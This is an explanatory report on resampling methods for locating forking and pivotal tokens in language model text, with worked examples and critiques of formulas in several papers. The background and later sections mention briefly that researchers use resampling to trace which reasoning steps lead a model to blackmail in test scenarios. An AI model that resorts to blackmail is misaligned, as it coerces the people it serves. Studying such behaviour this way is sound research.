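# Locating forking tokens in language model text by resampling continuations

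## Background: how a single token can change where a text ends

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At many positions, several tokens would fit, and the model chooses among them by a random draw. Most of these draws change little besides the wording, but a few determine which answer the text reaches. The tokens chosen in those few draws are called forking tokens. The most direct way to find one is to cut a finished text at some position, have the model write the rest again many times, and count how often each ending occurs. Researchers use this resampling to learn which steps of a model's reasoning produce its answer, and sometimes which steps lead to bad behaviour, such as blackmail in a test scenario.

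Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, illustrate the idea with the question of who the British head of state is. A model that has just written "The current year is" may continue with 2021 or 2024. The answer is likely to be Queen Elizabeth if it writes 2021 and King Charles if it writes 2024, so a wrong year can lead to a wrong answer even when every later step is sound.

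### From scores to tokens

Before each token, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a four-word vocabulary in *Speech and Language Processing*. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

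A decoding method then picks the next token using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about one time in three. Either way, the chosen token is added to the text, the network computes a new distribution, and the process repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

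A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10, the four words are almost equally probable. Many experiments also use top-p sampling, which keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their combined probability to pass a limit *p* and discards the rest.

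Before answering, a reasoning model samples many tokens of intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, in which it plans, calculates and sometimes backtracks. For the hard mathematics problems studied in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), the average trace ran to 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Asking the same question again produces a different trace and possibly a different answer. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a single trace is a poor basis for claims about why a model answered as it did, because it is only one draw from the model's distribution of traces.

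### Cutting a text and continuing it

Resampling starts from one finished text, the base path, which can be greedy or sampled. A prefix is the prompt plus the base path up to some position, and a continuation (or rollout) is a new completion that the model generates from that prefix to the end. Each continuation has an outcome, such as the letter of the answer to a multiple-choice question. In the blackmail scenarios of Macar and colleagues, the outcome is a second model's classification of the response as blackmail or not.

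The outcome distribution at a prefix is the share of continuations from that prefix that end in each possible outcome. If 70 of 100 continuations end in the answer 21, the estimated share of 21 is 0.70. To test a token, the experimenter replaces it with another, generates continuations from there, and compares the outcome distributions for the original token and the replacement.

A sufficiently absurd word will derail almost any text, so the replacements must be limited. Bigelow and colleagues give the example of forcing "coconut" into a story. They want to find forks that might actually occur when a model generates text, so they try only alternatives that the model gives a probability of at least 5%.

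### Formulas for entropy and distance

Three quantities recur throughout this literature. The first, token entropy, describes the next-token distribution and needs no continuations at all. If *p(w)* is the probability of token *w* at position *t*, then

H_t = −Σ_w p(w) log₂ p(w)

Entropy is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is zero when one token is certain and one bit when two tokens are equally likely. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy of the four-word example from 1.75 bits to 1.34 bits. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) clarify in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that "token entropy" is a property of the position and its distribution, so the same word can have high entropy in one place and almost none in another.

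The other two quantities compare outcome distributions, say *p* after one token and *q* after another. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences across the outcomes *k*:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common, and it is the same in both directions. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) weights the logarithm of the ratio instead:

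D_KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k log₂(p_k / q_k)

KL divergence is asymmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. It also has no upper limit, and it is infinite if an outcome occurs under *p* but never under *q*. With only a hundred or so continuations, a rare answer can easily be missing from one of the two sets by chance. Computing KL divergence from counts therefore requires a rule for handling zeros, while total variation distance can be computed without one.

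### A worked example: "Thus" or "So", "plus" or "times"

Suppose a model is solving a word problem whose correct answer is 21. It picks "Thus" or "So" at position 1 and later picks "plus" or "times" at position 2. Outcomes fall into two classes, 21 and any other answer.

| Position | Candidates and probabilities | Continuations ending in 21 | Token entropy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
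| 1 | "Thus" 0.50, "So" 0.50 | 70% and 70% | 1 bit | 0 |
| 2 | "plus" 0.95, "times" 0.05 | 73% and 13% | 0.29 bits | 0.60 |

Entropy is highest at position 1, where the model's two candidates are almost equally likely, but the choice between them makes no difference to the answer. At position 2 the model is nearly certain to choose "plus". Choosing "times" instead cuts the chance of reaching 21 from 73% to 13%. The KL divergence between the two answer distributions is 1.36 bits from "plus" to "times" and 1.14 bits in the other direction.

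Before the model chooses, the share of 21 is 70%, the weighted average of the shares after each choice (0.95 × 73% + 0.05 × 13%). The change in this share at position 2 therefore depends on which token the base path contains. With "plus", the share rises only from 70% to 73%, a total variation distance of 0.03, whereas with "times" it would fall by 57 points.

Swapping the two tokens gives 0.60, but comparing each position on the base path with the next may show almost no change. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) uses the second comparison to define forking points, with thresholds of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The changes along a base path through "plus" would stay below all three thresholds, so no fork would be registered.

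A fork that the model takes only one time in twenty can be worth finding, since about one in seven of the runs that miss 21 went through "times". But Bogdan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. Under those settings, the probability of "times" falls from 5% to 0.7%. Because "plus" alone passes the top-p limit, the software discards "times", and the same model no longer has a fork there. A map of forking tokens therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

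### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

Both *Thought Anchors* and *Thought Branches* describe their resampling as counterfactual. The word has a stricter sense, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) set out Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. Association concerns patterns in what one observes. Intervention concerns what happens, in general, when one changes something. A counterfactual concerns how one past event would have gone had something been different. Ravfogel and colleagues complain that research on language models uses these terms loosely.

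By that standard, resampling is an intervention, because it changes a token and then draws fresh randomness for everything that follows. A strict counterfactual would change the token but keep the original randomness. An ordinary sampler doesn't allow this, because it specifies how likely each token is but not which token the same randomness would have produced under different probabilities.

The Gumbel-Max model of token generation fills that gap. For every token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws an independent random number, called noise, from the Gumbel distribution. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability and outputs the token with the highest sum. Tokens chosen this way follow the next-token distribution exactly. All the randomness is in the noise, so an experimenter can record it, change one token, and reuse the same noise at every later position. Reusing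 the noise also favours the original wording. For example, if the sampler chose "A" with a probability of 0.6 against 0.4 for "B", and the change raises the probability of "A" to 0.7, the sampler is certain to choose "A" again.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) changed a character's name from Captain Lyra to Maeve in the opening sentence of a story, then regenerated the rest. With new random noise for sampling, the story diverged from the original after a few tokens. When they reused the original noise, it matched the original word for word through the next sentence and into the one after, then drifted away to a happy ending that the original lacked. Across 4,000 edited texts from two models, reusing the noise kept the rest of the text closer to the original than sampling with new noise did.

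Resampling measures how choosing "times" over "plus" changes the odds of reaching 21. The strict counterfactual concerns whether *this* run, which used "plus" and reached 21, would still have reached it with "times". The odds alone don't determine this. Given shares of 73% and 13%, the proportion of runs that would switch between 21 and another answer could be anything from 60% to 86%, depending on how the randomness in sampling carries over after the swap. (The lower figure is the total variation distance, which is always the smallest proportion of runs that must change.) For "Thus" and "So", the proportion could be anything from zero to 60%. A swap can therefore leave the odds unchanged and still change how a particular run ends, much as a new name did for Captain Lyra.

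The Gumbel-Max model picks one value from that range by assumption. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two causal models can agree about every intervention and still disagree about the counterfactuals, so no amount of sampled text can show which model is right. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, a 2025 paper, notes that token-level counterfactuals of this kind always raise the probability of the token that the model originally produced. This helps when the aim is to stay close to an existing text. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) work out noise that could have produced a student's essay, then use it to write an improved version that still resembles the original.

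The odds seem a better target than a replay for finding the tokens that decide an answer. They require no assumption about how the sampler works internally, and they describe what the model tends to do rather than what it did in one run. The methods in the following sections all draw fresh randomness. This report keeps their original terms, such as "counterfactual importance", but the quantities they refer to are interventional.

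### Two usages of "forking token"

A second term, "forking token", also has two meanings, and this ambiguity is more troublesome. Bigelow and colleagues introduced the term in December 2024 for a token that, if replaced, leads to a very different outcome, which they tested by resampling. Six months later, Wang and colleagues used it for high-entropy tokens because these often lead to different lines of reasoning. Their list of high-entropy words includes "Thus". In the worked example, "plus" is a forking token in the first sense and "Thus" is one in the second.

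Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) argue in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* that uncertainty about the next token does not reliably mean uncertainty about the outcome. If they are right, the two usages are not interchangeable. For example, a model may give similar probabilities to "company" and "company's", so the position has high entropy even though the choice makes no substantive difference. The entropy-based usage has nevertheless persisted. In September 2026, *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) still treats "forking-token selection" as ranking positions by entropy.

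From here on, we use "forking token" only for a token whose replacement with another probable token would markedly change the distribution of outcomes. Studies use different cutoffs for "probable" and "markedly". We call a token drawn from a spread-out distribution a "high-entropy token", whatever its effect on the outcome. We keep the terms separate because how often a token is both is an empirical question.

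## Early searches for tokens that change the chance of success, 2023 to 2024

Before anyone used continuations to look for forking tokens, researchers generated them from unfinished mathematical solutions to grade individual steps without paying people to do it. A machine can check a final answer more easily than an intermediate step, so one way to grade a step is to finish the solution from there many times and count how often the final answer is correct.

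In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A model called the completer, which need not be the model that wrote the solution, generated eight continuations from each step. The "soft" estimate of the step's quality is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer. The "hard" estimate is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. On 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the hard labels agreed with human labels 86% of the time when the completer wrote four continuations per step. More continuations made the hard labels worse, because a bad step is labeled good if even one continuation happens to reach the correct answer. If a model recovers from some mistake one time in ten, at least one of four continuations will succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of 64 almost always will.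 The soft estimate instead came closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) used the soft estimate in reinforcement learning, which has to identify the choices that led to good results in order to make them more likely. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common training algorithm, uses a second network to predict the value of each unfinished text. VinePPO instead averages the results of *K* continuations, nine by default. The credit for a step, called its advantage, is the value after the step minus the value before it. Most steps in solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, had an advantage close to zero, which is early evidence that few places in a text decide the result. Between 70% and 90% of VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of reference values computed from 256 continuations, compared with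 at most 65% of the network's. Much of VinePPO's accuracy probably comes from steps where success is almost certain or almost impossible. When the true value is 0.5, the closest estimates nine continuations can give are 4/9 and 5/9, which are both off by more than 0.05.

Generating continuations from every step takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the work with a binary search for the first wrong step. The method cuts a wrong solution in the middle and generates continuations from there. If any of them succeeds, the first error must lie in the second half, and if none does, it probably lies in the first. Repeating this on the chosen half soon leaves a single step. The search works only if no continuation recovers from an error.

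### Pivotal token search

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), Microsoft's report on a model with 14 billion parameters, applied a similar search to single tokens. The report defines a pivotal token as one that sharply changes the success probability, p(success | t₁, …, tᵢ), which is the chance that a continuation from the prefix t₁, …, tᵢ ends in a correct answer. The search estimates this probability by sampling continuations and checking each one against the known answer or, for code, a suite of tests.

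The search begins with the whole text as one segment and proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate the success probability just before the segment and just after it.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, p_gap, or if the segment is a single token, stop.
3. Otherwise, cut the segment in two and return to step 1 with each part.

When no segment is left to cut, the search keeps the single tokens that change the chance of success by at least p_gap. It also stores every estimate for reuse, since the end of one segment is the start of the next.

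The cut in step 3 doesn't fall halfway along the segment by length. It falls where the running total of the tokens' log-probabilities reaches half the total for the segment. Near-certain tokens add almost nothing to this total, so the cuts concentrate where the model had a real choice. This makes sense, because a near-certain token can hardly change the success probability. Let *q* be the probability of the chosen token, *s* the success probability after it, and *s′* the average success probability after all the alternatives. Before the choice, the success probability is *qs* + (1 − *q*)*s′*, so

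change = *s* − [*qs* + (1 − *q*)*s′*] = (1 − *q*)(*s* − *s′*)

The change can't exceed 1 − *q*, so with a threshold of 0.2, a token that the model chose with a probability above 80% can't be pivotal, however badly the alternatives would have turned out. The token "plus" in the earlier worked example is one such token.

Finding such tokens requires trying the alternatives. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) does this starting from a correct greedy solution. At each position, it replaces the token with each of the next most probable ones and completes the text greedily. A token counts as critical if every reasonable alternative leads to a wrong answer. This method could identify "plus", but a single greedy completion per alternative shows only whether that completion is correct, and can't be used to estimate the chance of success.

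### The report's examples

Abdin and colleagues illustrate pivotal tokens with a MATH problem given to OpenAI's GPT-4o at a temperature of 1. One cubic equation has roots *a*, *b* and *c*, and another has roots *a* + *b*, *b* + *c* and *c* + *a*. The task is to find the constant term *t* of the second. They generated 529 continuations after each token. The success probability started at 0.31 and had reached 0.42 when the model had to state what *t* corresponds to. It wrote "negative", as in "the negative of the product of the roots", and the success probability rose to 0.93. The model had given "negative" a probability of only 0.31, against 0.66 for "product", which would have left out the minus sign. By the formula above, the alternatives to "negative" succeeded about 19% of the time on average.

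A few words later the model wrote "(a", the start of an expression for the product, and the success probability fell from 0.95 to 0.71. This token had a probability of 0.12, while the most likely token, "t", had 0.88. Neither pivotal token was the most likely one at its position, but a token can be improbable without being pivotal. Many tokens in the same solution had a probability of 0.1 or less and changed the success probability by less than 0.2.

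A pivotal token also doesn't have to be a mistake. Another problem requires clearing the fractions from the equation 1/(2*x*) = (*r* − *x*)/7. Cross-multiplying and multiplying both sides by the denominators are equally valid, but phi-4 succeeded more often after cross-multiplying. In a Python example, the code has to test whether one number is twice another or exactly a third of it. After the first condition, the better continuation starts with "other % 3" and the worse one with "num * 2".

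The team applied the search only to questions with an initial success probability between 0.2 and 0.8, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard questions. With a threshold of 0.2, this range also guarantees that the search makes at least one cut. A finished text is either right or wrong, so its success probability is 1 or 0, which differs from the initial probability by at least 0.2.

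### Counting the prefixes

Suppose a correct solution has 64 tokens. Its success probability is 0.40 up to token 22, 0.90 from token 23 onwards, and 1 when the answer is complete. The threshold is 0.2, and for simplicity all tokens have the same log-probability, so each cut falls in the middle. The search first estimates the success probability for the bare prompt, 0.40, and then makes six cuts:

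| Segment cut | Prefix tested | Success probability there | Part that still contains a large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–64 | First 32 tokens | 0.90 | 1–32 |
| Tokens 1–32 | First 16 tokens | 0.40 | 17–32 |
| Tokens 17–32 | First 24 tokens | 0.90 | 17–24 |
| Tokens 17–24 | First 20 tokens | 0.40 | 21–24 |
| Tokens 21–24 | First 22 tokens | 0.40 | 23–24 |
| Tokens 23–24 | First 23 tokens | 0.90 | 23, which is pivotal |

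The search needs continuations from seven prefixes, including the prompt, while testing every token would need 64. At 100 continuations per prefix, that is 700 continuations instead of 6,400. The advantage grows with length because doubling the text adds only one more prefix. A text of 4,096 tokens with a single pivotal token would need 13 prefixes instead of 4,096. Each additional pivotal token adds at most about a dozen more prefixes.

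### Shifts that cancel

These savings mean that the search can miss large shifts that cancel each other out. Suppose that in the same solution, token 40 lowers the success probability from 0.90 to 0.30 and token 50 brings it back to 0.90. Both shifts are larger than the one at token 23. But the search finds neither token, because it compares only the two ends of the segment from 33 to 64, where the probabilities are 0.90 and 1.00, and then stops.

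The tokens the search finds depend on where the cuts fall. If the first cut came after token 45 instead of token 32, the search would find token 50 but miss token 23. The success probability would be 0.40 at the start of the first part and 0.30 at its end, so the search would discard that part, including the rise at token 23 and the fall at token 40.

Abdin and colleagues acknowledge the problem, saying that the search finds every pivotal token if the success probability is "near-monotone", meaning that it moves almost entirely in one direction. In their own GPT-4o example, the probability rises at "negative" and falls at "(a". Across a segment containing both, it would go from 0.42 to 0.71, a net change of 0.29, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, the search could have missed a jump of 51 percentage points.

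Later data suggest that such reversals are common. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) generated 64 continuations after every token of solutions by seven small models. On a problem from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, one token lowered Qwen3-4B's success probability from 0.69 to 0.34, and a later one lowered it from 0.44 to 0.16. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic, and the probability rose to 0.80. A segment covering all of this would show a change of only 0.11, so pivotal token search would discard it. Models that check and correct their own work seem especially likely to produce such dips.

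Ko and colleagues found at least one cliff token, their term for a token where the success probability drops sharply, in 358 solutions, and 32% of those solutions still reached the right answer. The true share of recoveries is hard to tell because some of the drops are probably noise. Depending on the model, between 9% and 48% of the cliff tokens had more than a 99% probability of being chosen. By the formula above, such a token can change the success probability by at most one percentage point, but only measured drops of about 18 points or more counted. The AIME example is more reliable, since a fall to 0.16 followed by a recovery to 0.80 is far too large to be chance.

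Noise also weakens a second claim by Abdin and colleagues, that their search finds *only* pivotal tokens. The claim is true for exact probabilities, but with 64 continuations per prefix and a success probability near 0.5, two estimates of the same probability will differ by 0.2 or more roughly one time in forty. Ko and colleagues criticise the fixed threshold for this reason and add a margin that depends on the expected noise.

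Testing every eighth prefix before splitting would partly solve the problem of cancelling shifts and take little compute. It would expose the dip between tokens 40 and 50 but would miss one that begins and ends between two test points. Testing every token removes the problem, but it took Ko and colleagues 4,047 GPU-hours for 1,610 solutions, or about two and a half GPU-hours each. Statistical smoothing, which researchers applied to this problem in 2026, can reduce the number of continuations needed.

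### Tokens from which no continuation succeeds

A month before the Phi-4 report, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, tested every token of wrong solutions by generating 64 continuations after each one. They defined the critical token as the first one after which no continuation succeeded, provided that fewer than 5% succeeded after every later token. In one solution the critical token was "owed", and replacing it with "paid" made the right answer much more likely. The rule picked out a token in all 100 of the wrong MATH solutions they examined and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K, which is unsurprising because the success probability of a wrong solution has to reach zero somewhere. The critical token differed from the error that human annotators had marked in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions. When the team blocked the critical token and made the model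 choose another, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, so many of these solutions were still recoverable at that point. But the rule finds where the success probability reaches zero, which may be well after the most damaging choice. If one token cuts the probability from 80% to 3% and a later one cuts it from 3% to zero, the rule selects the later one. Ko and colleagues make the same objection.

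Abdin and colleagues used tokens that change the chance of success in training on pairs of better and worse text. Lin and colleagues did too, but they located the tokens for this purpose with a method that needs less compute than sampling continuations.

### What a right-or-wrong outcome leaves out

All these methods sort outcomes into right and wrong. That suits training, where only the right answer matters, but it misses some forks. Suppose that before a token, half the continuations end in the correct answer, 21, and half in 24. After the token, half still end in 21, but the other half now end in 18. The success probability hasn't changed, so the token isn't pivotal, yet the total variation distance between the two outcome distributions is 0.50. Every pivotal token, however, does shift the full distribution, because the total variation distance is always at least as large as the change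 in success probability.

The loss is greatest on problems that a model never solves. The success probability is then zero throughout, so no token can be pivotal, even if one word determines which wrong answer the model gives. Many texts have no right answer. Some can be judged by another yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a response contains blackmail, but a story can end in more than two ways. Bigelow and colleagues, who published in the same month as the Phi-4 report, avoided both restrictions by resampling at every token and recording the full outcome distribution.

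## Forking Paths Analysis, December 2024

Bigelow and colleagues wanted to test their Forking Tokens Hypothesis, that replacing one token with a probable alternative can significantly change the outcome of the text that follows. They expected most tokens to affect only the wording. Some forks are obvious, since a story that begins "Billy woke up in a hotel" will differ from one that begins "Billy woke up in a spaceship". They thought forks might also occur where readers wouldn't expect them, such as in the choice between "in a" and "in the".

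Part of the hypothesis must be true. If a model gives different answers when it runs twice on the same question, some of its random draws must have caused the difference, because nothing else varies between the runs. But the influence might be concentrated in one or two tokens that settle an uncertain answer, or spread across hundreds that each contribute a little. The Forking Paths Analysis method can distinguish these cases because it estimates the outcome distribution at every token.

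### Mapping a text token by token

The sampling has four steps:

1. Generate a base path by greedy decoding, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens at every position.
2. At each position, list the candidates, which are the tokens with a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten.
3. For each candidate, generate 30 continuations from the prompt, the base path up to that position, and the candidate itself.
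4. Have a second model extract the final answer from each continuation.

The second model was Google's inexpensive Gemini 1.5 Flash. Short programs then standardized its output so that, for example, "1" and "1.0" counted as the same answer. Answers they couldn't parse, and any outside the six most common, went into a category called "Other".

The continuations yield two kinds of outcome distribution. The distribution after candidate *w* at position *t* is called o_{t,w}. The distribution for the position as a whole, o_t, is the average over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

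o_t = Σ_w p(w) o_{t,w}

o_t is the distribution over outcomes just before the model chooses a token, and each o_{t,w} is the distribution after it chooses a particular token w. At position 2 of the earlier worked example, the answer 21 has a 70% share in o_t, compared with 73% after "plus" and 13% after "times".

The analysis uses many tokens. Suppose the prompt and the base path are 100 tokens each, and an average of 1.5 candidates per position pass the 5% limit. At 30 continuations per candidate, that makes 4,500 continuations. Each involves about 200 tokens, including the prompt and prefix the model has to read, for a total of 900,000. Bigelow and colleagues report about a million tokens per base path, which cost them about $2.

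They also suggest that 10 to 20 continuations per candidate would do almost as well as 30, since the number of change points they found was very similar. This test is somewhat lenient because they took the smaller sets from the same 30 continuations, so the results would agree to some extent anyway. It also compared only the number of change points, not their positions.

### Continuations weighted twice

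The formula that the paper prints for o_{t,w} appears to contain a mistake. It is

o_{t,w} = Σ_s p(s) R(s)

where *s* is a continuation, p(s) is its probability, and R(s) is a list with a 1 for the answer that the continuation reaches and a 0 for every other answer. This would be correct if the sum ran over every continuation that the model could possibly write. But it runs over the 30 that the model did write, and sampling has already taken their probabilities into account, because a continuation that is twice as likely turns up twice as often. The right estimate is a plain count: if 21 of the 30 continuations end in an answer, its share is 70%. Multiplying by the probability again amounts to weighting each continuation by its probability squared.

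The extra weights can favor an answer just because the model words it in fewer ways. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 70% of the time, through seven wordings with a probability of 10% each, and a wrong answer the other 30% of the time, always in the same words. A plain count over many samples gives the right answer a share of 70%. With the extra weights, the right answer totals 7 × 0.1² = 0.07 and the wrong answer 0.3² = 0.09. After rescaling, the right answer's share is 44%, so the wrong answer leads.

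With real text, the distortion could be far greater. A continuation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with every token. If a typical token has a probability of about 0.6, a continuation 20 tokens shorter than another gets more than 20,000 times the weight. A single short continuation could outweigh the other 29 combined. The estimates would then favour short, formulaic text. They would also jump from one position to the next as different continuations came to dominate, and these jumps are easy to mistake for forks.

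It is unclear whether the software did this. The paper's text describes the same weighting as its formula, so the formula isn't a simple misprint. But in two examples, the distribution at the start of the text matches the answers from 300 complete responses, which the team describes as a histogram without mentioning weights. A severe distortion would probably have shown up in that comparison.

Bigelow and colleagues posted the preprint on 10 December 2024 and had not revised it by January 2026. They changed at least the abstract for ICLR, a machine learning conference, in April 2025. In the new abstract, their example of a surprising forking token is a space in place of a colon, while the preprint gives punctuation marks. In the preprint, they also promise the code "in the near future".

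The nearest thing to a correction is in *Forking Fast*. Bigelow and colleagues still describe the outcomes there as weighted by the probability of the continuation. But their formula for the sampling variance of an answer's share, with *n* continuations per candidate, is

Σ_w p(w)² o_{t,w} (1 − o_{t,w}) / n

where o_{t,w} now stands for the share of that one answer. This holds only if all continuations from the same candidate count equally. The noise they measured also matched the noise expected from plain counts to within about 2%, so the 2026 software, which is public, very likely counts correctly. Only the original code could settle the matter for the 2024 results.

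### Finding jumps along the base path

To look for forks, the team treats o_t as a time series in which each token is one step in time. The series has a separate line for each answer, and few tools can find several abrupt changes in many lines at once. The team therefore reduces it to a single number per position, called the drift:

y_t = ‖o_t − o_0‖

This is the Euclidean (L2) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, between the current outcome distribution and the first one. When probability shifts only between two answers, it is about 1.41 times the total variation distance.

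Reducing the series to one number can hide a change in the leading answer. Suppose A, B and C are equally likely at the start, and A's share then rises to 80%, leaving 10% each for B and C. The drift is 0.57. If a later token swaps the shares of A and B, the drift is still 0.57, even though B now leads and the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the swap is 0.70.

A program called BEAST then searches the drift for change points. It divides the series into segments and fits a straight line to each, with its own level and slope, so a slow trend can fit within one segment but a sudden jump needs a new one. BEAST is a Bayesian method, so it samples many plausible divisions instead of choosing a single best one. From these samples it estimates the probability of a change point at each position and the probability that the text contains *m* change points in total.

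A text counts as having a change point if at least one change point is more than nine times as probable as none, which means a probability above 90%. Bigelow and colleagues call this ratio a Bayes factor, but it is the posterior odds. A Bayes factor measures how much the data shift the odds, so it equals the posterior odds only if the prior odds were even. If the program had started by treating every number of change points from 0 to 10 as equally likely, the prior odds would have been 10 to 1 in favour of at least one. Posterior odds of 9 to 1 would then be slight evidence against a change point.

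The team did find false positives, which they trace to a different cause. BEAST rescales each series, so small fluctuations in a nearly flat series can look as large as real jumps in other series. To suppress these false positives, the team tuned the program's noise setting by hand and added random noise with a variance of 0.03 to the drift. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.17, equivalent to a shift of about 12 percentage points between two answers, so it probably hides small real forks as well as false ones. The team also tried other distance measures but kept the Euclidean one because its results best matched their own judgment of where the changes were.

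This seems reasonable for a first exploration, but it leaves the method without an independent estimate of its error rate. That matters because much of the fluctuation in such data is sampling noise, as Bigelow and colleagues later found with many more continuations.

### Forks that the base path doesn't take

A change point can appear only where the token chosen on the base path substantially changes the outcome distribution. In the worked example, choosing "plus" raises the drift by 0.04, far less than the noise the team adds, so the fork at position 2 does not show up in o_t. It does show up clearly in o_{t,w}, where the distributions for "plus" and "times" are 0.85 apart in Euclidean distance.

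To detect such forks, the team uses survival analysis, a technique best known from medicine, where it describes how many patients are still alive after a given time. Here, the base path "dies" if the model draws a token that would lead to a very different outcome. The hazard at a position, h(t), is the combined probability of all candidate tokens whose outcome distributions differ from that of the base path's token by more than a threshold ε. The main results use ε = 0.6. With two possible answers, a candidate must shift at least 42 percentage points from one to the other to pass this threshold. The hazard is zero at position 1, because "So" doesn't pass, and 0.05 at position 2, which is the probability of "Times", a candidate that does.

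To survive a text, the base path has to survive every position, so the standard formula multiplies the chances of surviving each one:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

For the two positions in the example, this gives 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. The paper instead prints

S(t) = 1 − h(1) × h(2) × … × h(t)

which is the chance that *at least one* position so far has passed without a fork. In the example it equals 1. It can never fall as the text goes on, and after a single position with no hazard it stays at 1 forever. Yet the curves that Bigelow and colleagues plot do fall, and they describe survival as decreasing while hazards build up. This mistake is almost certainly confined to the printed formula.

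The correct formula shows how rare forks add up. If a text has 30 forks like "times", each taken with a probability of 5%, the chance that it takes none of them is only 21%.

Survival is calculated from hazards measured along the base path, as though a model that picked a harmless alternative would then return to the original text word for word. But the model continues from the new wording, which has its own forks. Survival is therefore not quite the probability its name suggests, and it seems safer to treat it as a summary of how many forks lie along one text and how probable they are.

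### Results on seven tasks

The experiments used a text-completion version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For six of the tasks, the prompt told the model to think step by step. The team analysed 30 texts per task, except for HotpotQA, where they took about 18 from each of three difficulty levels. The study cost about $500.

| Task | What the model has to do | Texts with a change point | Mean survival at the end |
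|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Work out whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice word problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions by combining several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
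| StoryCloze | Write a five-sentence story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

Overall, about 68 of 234 texts (29%) had a change point. The samples for individual tasks are small. AQuA and GSM8K differ by one text, and the true rate for LastLetter could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 78%.

The high rate for LastLetter is also less interesting than it looks. In many of those texts, the outcome stays uncertain until GPT-3.5 writes the answer, and then the distribution collapses. AQuA and MMLU also have many change points near the end. These are forks by definition, but we would expect the outcome to settle when the answer is stated. Forks in the middle of a text are more informative, since they may correspond to steps in the reasoning. Most of the change points in HotpotQA, GSM8K and AQuA were in the middle.

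In stories, the outcome distribution often moved gradually towards one ending rather than changing sharply at a single token. This gradual change is the alternative to the forking tokens hypothesis. In CoinFlip, the distribution mostly didn't move, because GPT-3.5 put nearly all the probability on one answer from the start.

The results also depend on how the second model labels the answers. In some HotpotQA texts, it worded nearly identical answers differently and the analysis counted them as separate outcomes, so a fork between them would reflect only a difference in wording.

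The survival results look more dramatic than the change point results. In most of the texts, survival ended below 0.2 for every threshold up to 0.9. Bigelow and colleagues conclude that a text's outcome distribution is likely to undergo a major shift during sampling, and that an estimate of a model's confidence from a single response may be very unstable.

But the figure of 0.20 for CoinFlip is hard to reconcile with the rest. Suppose one answer's share stays close to 100% throughout a text. If an alternative with a 5% probability would cut this share by 42 points, it lowers the average before the choice by about two points, and avoiding it raises the share by the same amount. It takes 31 such alternatives to bring survival down to 0.20. Avoiding all of them should raise the answer's share by about 65 points, but a share that starts near 100% can't rise that much.

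Ordinary sampling noise can't explain the 42-point difference, because two sets of 30 continuations will almost never differ that much when nearly all continuations end in the same answer. The extra weighting might be part of the explanation, since it could let one odd continuation dominate a whole set. But that should also have caused visible spikes in o_t, at least where it affected the base path's own token. Whatever the reason, someone should recalculate the survival figures with unweighted counts before anyone relies on them.

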